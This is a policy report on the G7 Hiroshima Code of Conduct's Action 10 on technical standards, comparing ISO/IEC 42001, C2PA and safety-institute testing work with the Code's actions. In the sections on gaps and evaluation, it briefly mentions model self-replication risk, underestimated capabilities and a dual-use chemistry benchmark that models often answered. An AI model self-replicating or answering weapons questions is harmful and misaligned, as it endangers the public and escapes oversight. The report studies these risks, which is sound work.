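# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct and International Technical Standards

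## What does the Code ask organisations to do about technical standards?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) sets out 11 voluntary actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. These systems include generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed the Code and called on developers to commit to applying it.

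The Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process. In their Hiroshima summit communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Global Partnership on AI. In the same paragraph, they encouraged the development and adoption of international technical standards. The G7's digital ministers had already resolved on 30 April to raise awareness of international work on AI standards, build stakeholders' ability to take part in it, and encourage adoption of the results.

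The Code is voluntary. It carries no penalties and creates no authority to judge compliance. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it. The G7 asks organisations to follow the Code's actions while governments develop more lasting rules, and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. Organisations are to take a "risk-based approach", which roughly means matching their effort to the danger. Hiroki Habuka pointed out that this term is ambiguous in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on the G7 texts of spring 2023 for the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four risk classes by purpose and user, while the framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has organisations weigh the size and likelihood of harm for each system.

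In shortened form, the 11 actions are:

1. Test for risks and reduce them, before and after release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use.
3. Publish what each system can do, where it falls short and what it suits.
4. Share safety information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Secure models, data and premises against outsiders and insiders.
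7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
8. Put research on risks and their mitigation first.
9. Direct advanced AI at problems such as climate, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Look after data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

Most of the Code's eleven actions concern what a developer does with its own systems. Action 10 concerns technical standards, which a developer writes jointly with others and which could affect how it carries out several of the other actions.

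### Standards, conformity and certification

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised process, that sets requirements, guidance or definitions for a product, process or organisation. Standards development organisations (SDOs) write and maintain these documents. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) lists the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineers' association IEEE among the prominent SDOs. SDOs seek consensus among a broad set of participants, which takes time, and they review each finished standard to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

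A bicycle helmet standard, for example, specifies how much of a blow the shell must absorb in a drop test and how a laboratory should run that test. A helmet that meets these requirements conforms to the standard. The maker can run the test itself and print the result on the box, which is called self-declaration, or pay an outside body to examine the helmet and issue a certificate, which is called certification. To reassure buyers that the certifier is competent, an official authority can check its competence and recognise it, which is called accreditation. None of these steps makes the standard compulsory, but a law or a big customer can.

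The helmet firm might also hold a certificate for a management system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties, assesses risks and corrects faults. The certificate gives information about the firm but no direct information about the helmet's shell. The distinction matters for AI because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, and the International Chamber of Commerce calls it the cornerstone of the field's core international standards.

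### The wording of Action 10

Action 10 is headed "Advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards". It asks organisations to help write standards and to use them, but the condition "where appropriate" applies only to use. On a plain reading, a developer that finds no existing standard suitable need not adopt one, but is still asked to help write better ones.

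To "advance" adoption of a standard could mean adopting it oneself or persuading others to adopt it. The text under the heading points more towards an organisation's own practice, since the G7 refers there to "use" and to working with SDOs when organisations develop their own methods and policies. The text also names the relevant areas, nearly all of which connect to a request elsewhere in the Code.

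| Area named in Action 10 | Related request elsewhere in the Code |
|---|---|
| Testing methodologies | Action 1: internal and independent external tests at several points in a system's life |
| Public reporting | Action 3: transparency reports for significant new releases |
| Cybersecurity policies | Action 6: risk assessments, access controls and safeguards against insiders |
| Watermarking, content authentication and provenance | Action 7: data that identify the service or model behind a piece of content |
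| Ways to tell AI-generated content from other content | Action 7: tools with which users can check whether a given system made something |

Action 10 gives far more attention to watermarking and provenance than to anything else. Provenance means information on where a piece of content came from, including whether AI made it, and a watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. The topic appears near the start, in the list of areas, and in a closing sentence where the G7 encourages "interoperable" standards, meaning ones that work across different companies' systems. This emphasis has a practical reason. A company's cybersecurity policy can work well even if no other company has one like it, but a watermark that only its maker's software can read is of little use to somebody looking at a picture that any of several dozen models might have produced.

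The list does not mention risk management (the subject of Action 5), incident reporting or data quality, so they can be covered only by the catch-all "other measures". The omission of risk management is a little odd, since it is the subject of some of ISO and IEC's best-known work on AI.

The condition "where appropriate" was added late in the drafting. On 7 September 2023 the G7's digital ministers published ten possible principles, the last of which included "alignment with internationally recognized technical standards". By October "alignment with" had become "adoption of", preceded by "where appropriate". Adoption is the more definite act, since a company can claim to be aligned with a document that it follows only in spirit, but the new wording also allows exceptions, which the September wording did not. Dropping "recognized" may also have narrowed the range of standards covered, because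 a national or industry document that many countries respect could pass as internationally recognised without being an international standard. This last point is inferred from the wording alone.

A shorter version of the request appears in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the companion text on which the Code builds. Its tenth principle mentions only watermarking and work with SDOs. The Code adds testing, cybersecurity, public reporting and the sentence on distinguishing AI-generated content from other content. The Code's wording is also gentler. In the Principles, advancing standards "includes" contributing to them, whereas in the Code organisations "are encouraged to" contribute. The G7 often uses "should" elsewhere in the Code, for instance about keeping model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)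 in a secure environment, but in Action 10 it only encourages.

The Code's duty on standards is stronger under Action 4, which covers information sharing, than under Action 10, but the standards it refers to are less clearly defined. Under Action 4, organisations "should" establish or join mechanisms to develop and, where appropriate, adopt "shared standards, tools, mechanisms, and best practices" for safety, security and trustworthiness. Three laboratories that agreed on a common way to test for dangerous chemistry knowledge would have a shared standard in this sense, even if no SDO was involved and no international technical standard resulted. Other actions rely on common methods without mentioning them. Under Action 5, for example, an organisation's policies should apply "a risk management framework" across the life of its systems, but the organisation chooses the framework.

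### What the text leaves open

The Code does not name any technical standard or SDO. It sets no deadline for organisations to join a committee or adopt anything, and it does not state that meeting a standard counts as carrying out the related action.

The G7 names no specific technical standards, although on human rights it refers companies to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. It could have named technical standards in the same way.

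There were decent reasons not to name particular standards in the Code. G7 members regulate AI differently. At the time of the summit, Habuka contrasted the EU and Canada, which were promoting comprehensive binding rules, with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which preferred guidance for particular sectors. A standard chosen to fit one of these systems might not suit another. Timing is the better argument, though. The International Chamber of Commerce acknowledges that standards-setting is often slow compared with AI development, and its own survey of the field supports this. The ISO/IEC standard on assessing the impact of AI systems dates from 2025, and guidance on threats specific to AI security was still unfinished in July of that year. A list fixed in October 2023 would have included neither. The G7 describes the Code as a "living document", subject to review, and a general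 reference to international standards covers new ones without anyone having to amend the text.

However, no developer can fail Action 10, because the G7 gave no criterion for "appropriate" and appointed no one to apply it. Each developer judges its own compliance. One developer might have engineers on several ISO committees and security practices certified by an accredited auditor. Another might send an observer to a single meeting and then decide that no existing standard is appropriate for its models. Both can report that they follow the Code, and the text does not help an outsider compare them.

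The reasons for openness explain why the Code has no fixed list of standards. They explain less well why it has no dated annex, which would suit a living document and which the G7 could revise without changing the 11 actions. They hardly explain why the Code does not say what conformity with a standard would count for. Without naming any standard, the G7 could have said that an organisation may cite conformity with a relevant one as evidence for the matching action.

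EU law has a stronger mechanism of this kind. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard (one officially matched to the Act) can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The International Chamber of Commerce describes these standards as a clear path to this "presumption of conformity". But a presumption needs somebody to accept or rebut it, and the Code, unlike the EU, has no regulators to do that. So the gap exists mostly because the Code is voluntary, and better drafting of Action 10 would have closed only a little of it.

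Habuka had noticed a related gap in the G7's spring 2023 texts, which did not explicitly address the link between regulation and standards. He worried that companies could still face inconsistent rules after international standards existed, unless governments aligned their regulations and liability systems with those standards. He still thought standards were useful as a common baseline that countries with different laws could each use to assess the same system. But he called them "not a panacea", because issues such as bias and explainability also need continuing discussion with the people a system affects.

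In April 2023 the G7's ministers planned a workshop whose topics included auditing and "potential certification schemes", but the Code mentions neither auditing nor certification. It encourages independent external testing of AI systems, and self-assessment of how the organisation carries out the actions, but does not call for an outside audit of the organisation against a standard.

### Later G7 statements on standards

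On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers extended the principles behind the Code, including the one on standards, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". They also promised proposals for monitoring how organisations apply the Code. After that, most of what the G7 said about the Code concerned monitoring, and standards tended to appear elsewhere in the same documents or not at all.

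The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), from a meeting in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March, includes a general paragraph on digital technologies. In it, the ministers reaffirmed their support for "private sector-led standards development" with wide participation, and stressed the role of international standards across all the digital topics in the declaration, including AI. The paragraphs on the Code itself and the related annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, deal with monitoring and with winning more supporters. The passage in the declaration most similar to Action 10 encourages the development and adoption of international technical standards "where appropriate", but it concerns quantum technologies.

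At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, the G7 leaders committed to closer coordination between their governments' AI institutes and offices, partly to "advance international standards for AI development and deployment". The contributors here are public bodies, whereas under Action 10 they are the organisations that build or study AI.

The joint statement from the G7 ministers' meeting in Cernobbio on 15 October 2024 does not mention technical standards. It covers the pilot of the reporting framework, the OECD questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code, and plans for a "brand" to identify those that take part. It mentions interoperability only in relation to the members' governance approaches and digital identity systems. In the Montréal declaration of 9 December 2025, the G7 ministers backed the reporting framework in their section on AI but put "standards development"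 under supply chains.

The G7 ministers came somewhat closer to addressing technical standards in their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026. They welcomed the continued work of a contact group on digital standards, but did not state any task for it under the Code, and commended a revised version of the reporting framework. They also announced discussions with the OECD and members of an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. On synthetic content, where Action 10 is most specific, they planned for national experts to share technical advances and best practices in detection, and pointed to a French open-source tool that combines the results of several detectors. They did not call for a common standard for marking synthetic content.

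## Which existing standards cover what the Code asks for?

The Code names no technical standard, so a developer that wants to adopt one has to work out which document fits which action. Many candidates come from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and had 61 projects under way. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, fits one of the Code's actions closely and several others loosely. Developers mostly have to look outside SC 42 for standards on content provenance, the topic the G7 stressed most in Action 10.

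### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, less than two months after the Code, so the G7 could not have cited the finished text. The standard covers management systems and can be applied by any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. It first decides and records what the management system will cover, such as the whole firm or only the team behind the ranking tool. Top management then issues an AI policy and makes someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard.

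The firm then carries out a risk assessment. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, identifies the risks, and estimates how likely they are and how they would affect the firm, individuals and society. One risk might be that the software marks down people who took years out to raise children. The firm must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers only the consequences for people and societies. This assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An employer might misuse the software, for instance, by rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The firm then uses the results in its risk assessment.

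The firm then chooses its controls, which are measures that change or contain a risk. It checks its choice for omissions against an annex to the standard, which lists 38 controls on subjects that include data quality, event logs and suppliers. The firm adds controls of its own where the annex falls short. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and explains why each control was included or left out. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

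Once the system is running, the firm repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It also conducts internal audits, choosing auditors for their impartiality, and top management reviews the whole system. If an auditor finds two months of event logs missing, the firm has to correct the fault, look for its cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and record what it did.

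The first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 was still current in mid-2026. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows that CEN, a European standards body, approved it unmodified as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. The EU's AI Act regulates individual AI systems, with an emphasis on product safety, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation works, so the standard's European status does not make it a shortcut to complying with the Act. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, makes the same distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

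### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not show that any particular model is safe. ISO (2023) contrasts the standard's organisation-wide approach with "looking at the details of specific AI applications".

The auditor would check that the recruitment firm had assessed the risk of bias, chosen controls and kept the required records. The auditor would not normally run thousands of applications through the software to see whom it rejects. The certificate is still worth something, since a firm with no process for testing its tool would struggle to justify that to an auditor. But the firm sets the pass mark for those tests, and an outsider can't tell from the certificate whether it was high or low.

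The AIQI Consortium explains that the "organisation" in ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department, so a company might hold a certificate for the team that runs its customer service chatbot but not for the team that trains its largest model. A new organisation may also be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show that the right procedures and governance are in place. The auditor would then have very little operating history to examine.

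### The standards around it

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and concepts, and ISO/IEC 42001 relies on its definitions. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), it came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it is an awkward fit for a Code about generative AI and foundation models. SC 42 has been working on an amendment that, according to the German standards body DIN (2025), adds terms for generative AI. The amendment was still unpublished in spring 2026, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAmd1:2025* (2025) gives March 2027 as the date for the European version. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025.

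ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. It contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a risk process but leaves much of the method open, and repeatedly refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, similarly gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to carry one out and how to document it. IEC (2025) says the standard addresses the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable applications on individuals and societies. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template, which would help an organisation starting from scratch under ISO/IEC 42001.

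ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the auditors. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles matters such as data quality and transparency. Certification bodies had no published standard of this kind for the first year and a half of ISO/IEC 42001, so the date on an early certificate is worth checking.

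### Provenance and watermarking

The provenance control in ISO/IEC 42001 covers the data that go into an AI system, while Action 7 of the Code concerns the content the system produces. The standard comes closest to Action 7 in its guidance on information for users, which mentions a notice that AI created an image as one example.

The main specification for marking content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its provenance records are called Content Credentials.

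Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. The software creates a record that identifies the tool and notes that AI generated the picture. The record also includes a hash of the picture, a string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image. The company behind the generator signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A newspaper that receives the file can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a digital certificate identifying the company. If somebody has altered the record, the signature check fails, and if somebody has altered the picture, the hash no longer matches. A picture editor who crops the image in compatible software can add a second signed record, linked to the first, to the file.

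The record is easy to lose. It is usually stored in the file as metadata, which many websites remove when people upload pictures. A screenshot produces a new file without the record, and anyone who wants to deceive can delete the record. A missing record therefore doesn't show where a picture came from, since it could come from an ordinary camera or from a model whose maker never signs anything. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that it still matches the file, but the signer may have lied about what the record says.

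If a picture loses its C2PA record, software can use an invisible watermark in the picture to find a stored copy. But the C2PA specification covers only how a record refers to a watermark and leaves the watermark's design to others, so it only partly covers Action 10, which explicitly mentions watermarking.

It is also unclear whether Content Credentials count as an international technical standard. C2PA is an industry coalition, and it has taken its specification to ISO to give it that status. In 2025 the ISO version, ISO 22144, was still a draft. That year, ISO and IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, ISO/IEC 21617-1, which builds on C2PA's approach and comes from the subcommittee for image and audio formats. IEC, ISO and ITU also run a joint forum, the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which published a survey of existing standards and a paper for policymakers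 in July 2025. The forum can point out gaps and overlaps, but its participants have to produce the standards.

### Matching standards to the Code's actions

ISO's policy brief *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* argues that standards turn high-level principles into concrete steps. The Code is a reasonable test of that claim. The G7 did not attach a list pairing the Code's actions with standards. The contacts needed to produce one exist, since ISO names the OECD, which runs the Code's reporting framework, among the organisations in liaison with SC 42.

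The ratings in the table are an unofficial reading of the texts, and other readers could reasonably rate some actions differently. "Strong" means an organisation meeting the standards would have carried out most of the action. "Partial" means it would have carried out some of the action, or would have a process with no set level of performance. Besides the documents already described, the table includes ISO/IEC 27001 on information security management, ISO/IEC 27701 on privacy and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality.

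| Code action | Closest standards | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for and reduce risks | ISO/IEC 42001, 23894, 42005 | Partial | They cover test plans and criteria, but set no tests for dangerous capabilities and do not require independent testers |
| 2. Deal with incidents and misuse after release | ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | It covers monitoring and a channel for complaints, with little on detecting deliberate misuse |
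| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limits | ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | Users must receive information, but the public need not |
| 4. Share safety information | ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | It requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but no sharing among developers |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | ISO/IEC 42001, 23894 | Strong | Nearly every element has a counterpart except public disclosure |
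| 6. Secure models, data and premises | ISO/IEC 27001, 42001 | Partial | They provide a security process, but set no level of protection for model weights |
| 7. Help users recognise AI content | C2PA, ISO/IEC 21617-1 | Partial | Signed records work, but people can remove them |
| 8. Put risk research first | None | Absent | How a company spends its research budget is its own decision |
| 9. Address global challenges | None | Absent | SC 42 has published a document on beneficial AI, but no standard decides what a company builds |
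| 10. Help develop and adopt standards | None | Absent | A company does this by taking part, not by conforming |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | ISO/IEC 5259, 27701, 42001 | Strong | Data quality and privacy are well covered, copyright much less so |

The three absences matter less than the partial matches, because Actions 8 to 10 concern priorities and participation, which are poor subjects for a technical standard. The partial matches include most of the actions that bear directly on whether an advanced model is dangerous. SC 42 may improve some of these matches. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee's new projects include AI incident reporting, risks in generative AI and a series on testing AI systems.

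### Action 5 in detail

A developer that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 across its whole business can use that conformity to help show that it carries out Action 5. The Code asks for governance processes to identify, assess, prevent and address risks, where feasible throughout the life of an AI system. The developer's risk assessments and its plan for dealing with the results already provide these processes. Under the Code, the developer should also apply a risk management framework and update its policies regularly. The standard supplies much of the framework and requires regular management reviews. The Code also expects staff to be familiar with their duties, and the standard requires the developer to make sure that people are competent, know the AI policy and understand what happens if they do not follow the management system's requirements.

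In some respects, ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than Action 5. It requires a developer to justify the controls it leaves out and to have a manager formally accept the remaining risk, neither of which the G7 asks for. Both steps create a written record, which makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody made the decision.

The match is weaker on disclosure. Action 5 expects organisations to disclose their governance policies and how they implement them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the AI policy to be available to interested parties "as appropriate", but a developer could show its risk assessment and statement of applicability only to its auditor and still conform. Action 5 also asks organisations to disclose, where appropriate, their privacy policies on personal data, user prompts and model outputs. For privacy, ISO/IEC 42001 mostly refers organisations to ISO/IEC 27701. A full-scope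 certificate is therefore good evidence that a developer has risk management policies and applies them, but the developer must publish more than the standard requires to fulfil Action 5.

### Where the match is weakest

Action 1 of the Code lists risks that developers should attend to in testing, starting with the risk that a model could make it easier for people, including non-state groups, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The requirements, controls and guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 do not mention this risk. The standard's annex on sources of risk covers poor data, hardware faults, lack of transparency, immature technology and similar problems. These mostly cause systems to malfunction, but a model that helps someone with a pathogen is dangerous because its help is accurate. The guidance discusses misuse, but with examples such as election interference and deepfakes.

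The Code also names the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering this where it addresses systems that keep learning, and so change their behaviour, after release. A developer could use the monitoring and event logs it requires to look for attempts at self-replication, but the standard contains no test for whether a model is capable of it. SC 42 also does not seem to treat work on the most advanced systems as urgent. In the plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1, one working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) under work five or more years away.

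Existing standards partly cover the security of model weights. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists "model stealing" as a security threat specific to AI, and the standard recommends combining its system with ISO/IEC 27001 where security needs thorough treatment. An organisation that did so would have a serious process for controlling access. But the Code includes more specific measures, such as limited access to weights and a robust programme for detecting insider threats. A general security standard leaves the organisation to decide how strong an attacker it should be able to resist, and protection suited to a payroll database may be quite wrong for the weights of an advanced model.

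Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that a management system can cover any risk an organisation chooses to list. The text supports this, since it defines risk very broadly, states that the annex of controls is not exhaustive, and requires extra controls where the listed ones are not enough. A general standard can also cover dangers that nobody had thought of when it was drafted, which a fixed list would miss.

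"Chooses to list" slightly understates what the standard requires, because the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse. A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons can hardly claim that such misuse is unforeseeable. If its assessment left this misuse out, a competent auditor would have good grounds to object.

In practice, much depends on which risks organisations think to include. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, a blog post for the British Standards Institution, Adams listed the risks that early adopters wanted to control: bias, poor explainability, blind trust in outputs, hallucination, intellectual property and leaks of commercial data. Weapons and self-replication were not among them. This is weak evidence about the leading AI laboratories, because many of the concerns, such as staff typing secrets into ChatGPT, were those of businesses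 using AI. But it suggests that ordinary experience of applying the standard, which auditors also draw on, will not prepare anyone for the gravest risks in the Code.

Listing a risk does not settle how much of it is acceptable. Two laboratories could both include biological weapons in their risk assessments and make different release decisions. One might refuse to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making such weapons. The other might release such a model with a filter on its answers and have a senior manager sign to accept the remaining risk. If each followed its own criteria and kept its records in order, both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and receive certificates that look the same.

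## How are new standards made, and what do AI safety institutes add?

The largest gap in existing standards is in testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Filling it requires new standards, which the first half of Action 10 asks developers to help write. Developers can take part in the formal process at ISO and IEC, but it is slow. AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and develop testing methods, now publish technical guidance more quickly, mostly outside that process.

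### From proposal to publication

Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that ISO and IEC act on proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda, and that each country has a single member in ISO. Suppose the British member wants a standard for testing whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) stay within the limits their users set. It sends a proposal to SC 42, whose members vote on it over about three months. According to ISO, a majority of the participating members must approve, and at least five must actively support the project and nominate experts. The second condition keeps the committee from starting projects that too few members would work on.

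ISO/IEC rules divide the development of a standard into seven stages, from preliminary work to publication. After the proposal, a working group of the nominated experts writes a draft, and the committee comments on successive versions until most objections are resolved. The national members then vote on the draft over about 12 weeks, in a stage known as the enquiry. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's voting participants approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the experts make technical changes after that, a shorter final vote follows. The process usually takes about three years.

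Revision adds further delay, because committees typically revise a standard every five years. Fort notes that they can start sooner, as SC 42 did with the generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989. The number of standards SC 42 is developing also rose by about three quarters between August 2024, when Fort counted 35, and September 2025.

Companies have no vote in ISO, so they take part mainly through the national committee that decides how their country will vote. An engineer on that committee can help write a proposal, join the international working group as one of the country's experts, and draft comments for the national body to submit. Early participation probably matters most, because the structure of a document is hard to change by the enquiry stage. Companies or their engineers can also join IEEE or an industry coalition such as C2PA directly.

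All of this takes a lot of staff time, which favours large firms. Fort also worries about industry capture because the national members of SC 42 are general standards organisations, mostly without deep expertise in AI, and depend on whichever experts from their own countries take part.

### Why tests of advanced models are hard to standardise

Tests of AI models stop being useful much sooner than a drop test for bicycle helmets, which lasts for decades. The international network of AI safety institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), warns about this in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Once the best models all score highly on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. A model's training data may also have included the test questions, which inflates its score.

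Keeping the questions secret helps with the second problem, but a standard is a published document. For example, the company Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem with the US government's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm, and Scale withholds the data so that models cannot learn them. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached roughly 67%, and even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. A standard could describe how to build and run a test like this, but publishing the questions would let models learn them.

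Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by refining the prompts. NAAIMES cautions that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model badly, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when they are testing whether it can help with a biological weapon. A standard would have to specify how much effort is enough, and that amount may be different for the next model.

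Experts have so far agreed mainly on general principles. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST published with draft guidance in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the network's December 2025 meeting, lists points of agreement such as stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting methods so that others can repeat them, and giving the uncertainty in the results. The members had not settled how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, or how much evaluators should publish.

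ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* compares the situation to buying a car from a dealer who insists it is very fast and very safe but has no figures. The comparison is fair, except that everyone already understands what a speedometer measures. Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Standardising today's methods in detail might therefore keep poor measurements in use for a long time.

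The people who know most about these methods work at a few laboratories and institutes. The practices in NIST's January draft, for example, come partly from its experience evaluating advanced models with leading US developers. A standards committee needs these people's expertise, but their methods may have changed by the time it finishes a standard.

### Three models for the institutes

Fort tries to solve this problem in her paper. She argues that the institutes suit standards work because they have their own technical experts, work with one another internationally, and can bring companies and researchers together while representing the public. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) similarly argue in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes' expertise and funding help make standard-setting faster and its results better.

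Fort compares three arrangements. In the first, institutes from the signatories of the Seoul Declaration would write common standards for themselves. Ten countries, mostly US allies, and the European Union signed the declaration at the May 2024 AI summit. In the second, the United States would negotiate standards with China, perhaps with the other signatories present. In the third and most inclusive, SC 42 would keep the work, and the institutes would advise their national members there and perhaps supply experts. Fort rates each arrangement on responsiveness (how well it keeps up with AI), legitimacy (whether a broad range of countries and interested groups would trust it) and expertise.

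| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier AI models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, and some are debatable. The "low" rating for legitimacy seems harsher than Fort's text, which says that the Seoul group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease" its legitimacy and that the institutes' reputation could raise it among allies. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is an odd example for SC 42, because Fort also reports that NIST thought it needed more basic science before anyone standardised it.

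Her main proposal, that the models can operate side by side, holds up better than the individual ratings. The institutes would draft tests and management standards in a small group and then submit them to SC 42. She acknowledges that most institutes had no mandate to write standards, so governments would have to give them one, along with more staff.

### The US centre

The US institute has changed its name twice since Fort wrote. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it within NIST as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI in general.

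NIST's closest link to the formal process is its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025. NIST asks the public what a standard should cover, publishes an outline and then a full draft, revises it, and submits the result to an SDO as a proposal. The pilot covers two subjects: public documentation of models and datasets, and a general framework for testing. NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026. The testing draft was still an outline that month, and NIST does not intend it to cover specific test methods.

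Both subjects match areas in Action 10 (public reporting and testing), although NIST's page on the project doesn't mention the Code. NIST first offered four subjects, including synthetic content, the area the G7 stressed most. It left synthetic content out of the pilot after consulting stakeholders and trying to avoid overlap with existing projects.

NIST also publishes voluntary guidance that may never become a formal standard, such as the January 2026 draft on automated tests. The guidance most relevant to the Code's concern about weapons is a draft of 24 November 2026, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

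NIST started a programme on AI agents on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST immediately asked for comments on how to secure agents and how to establish their identity and permissions. Three days later, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US officials discussed agent protocols with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI at a summit in India. The protocols included Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools and data. Helping to develop such a protocol is in the spirit of Action 10, but the protocol does not become an international technical standard until an SDO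 adopts the text. NIST's announcement does not cite the Code.

Fort's model of cooperation with China looks less likely than it did in 2024. The centre's mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems for security flaws and foreign influence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which is very different from negotiating a shared incident plan with China.

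### The British and Japanese institutes and the network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contributes to standards mainly through tools and shared methods. Its open-source software Inspect lets different evaluators run the same tests, which can make practice more uniform before any committee has agreed on a text. The UK has coordinated the international network since December 2025. The institute's reports on the network's discussions cover testing methods, which Action 10 of the Code names, but do not mention the Code.

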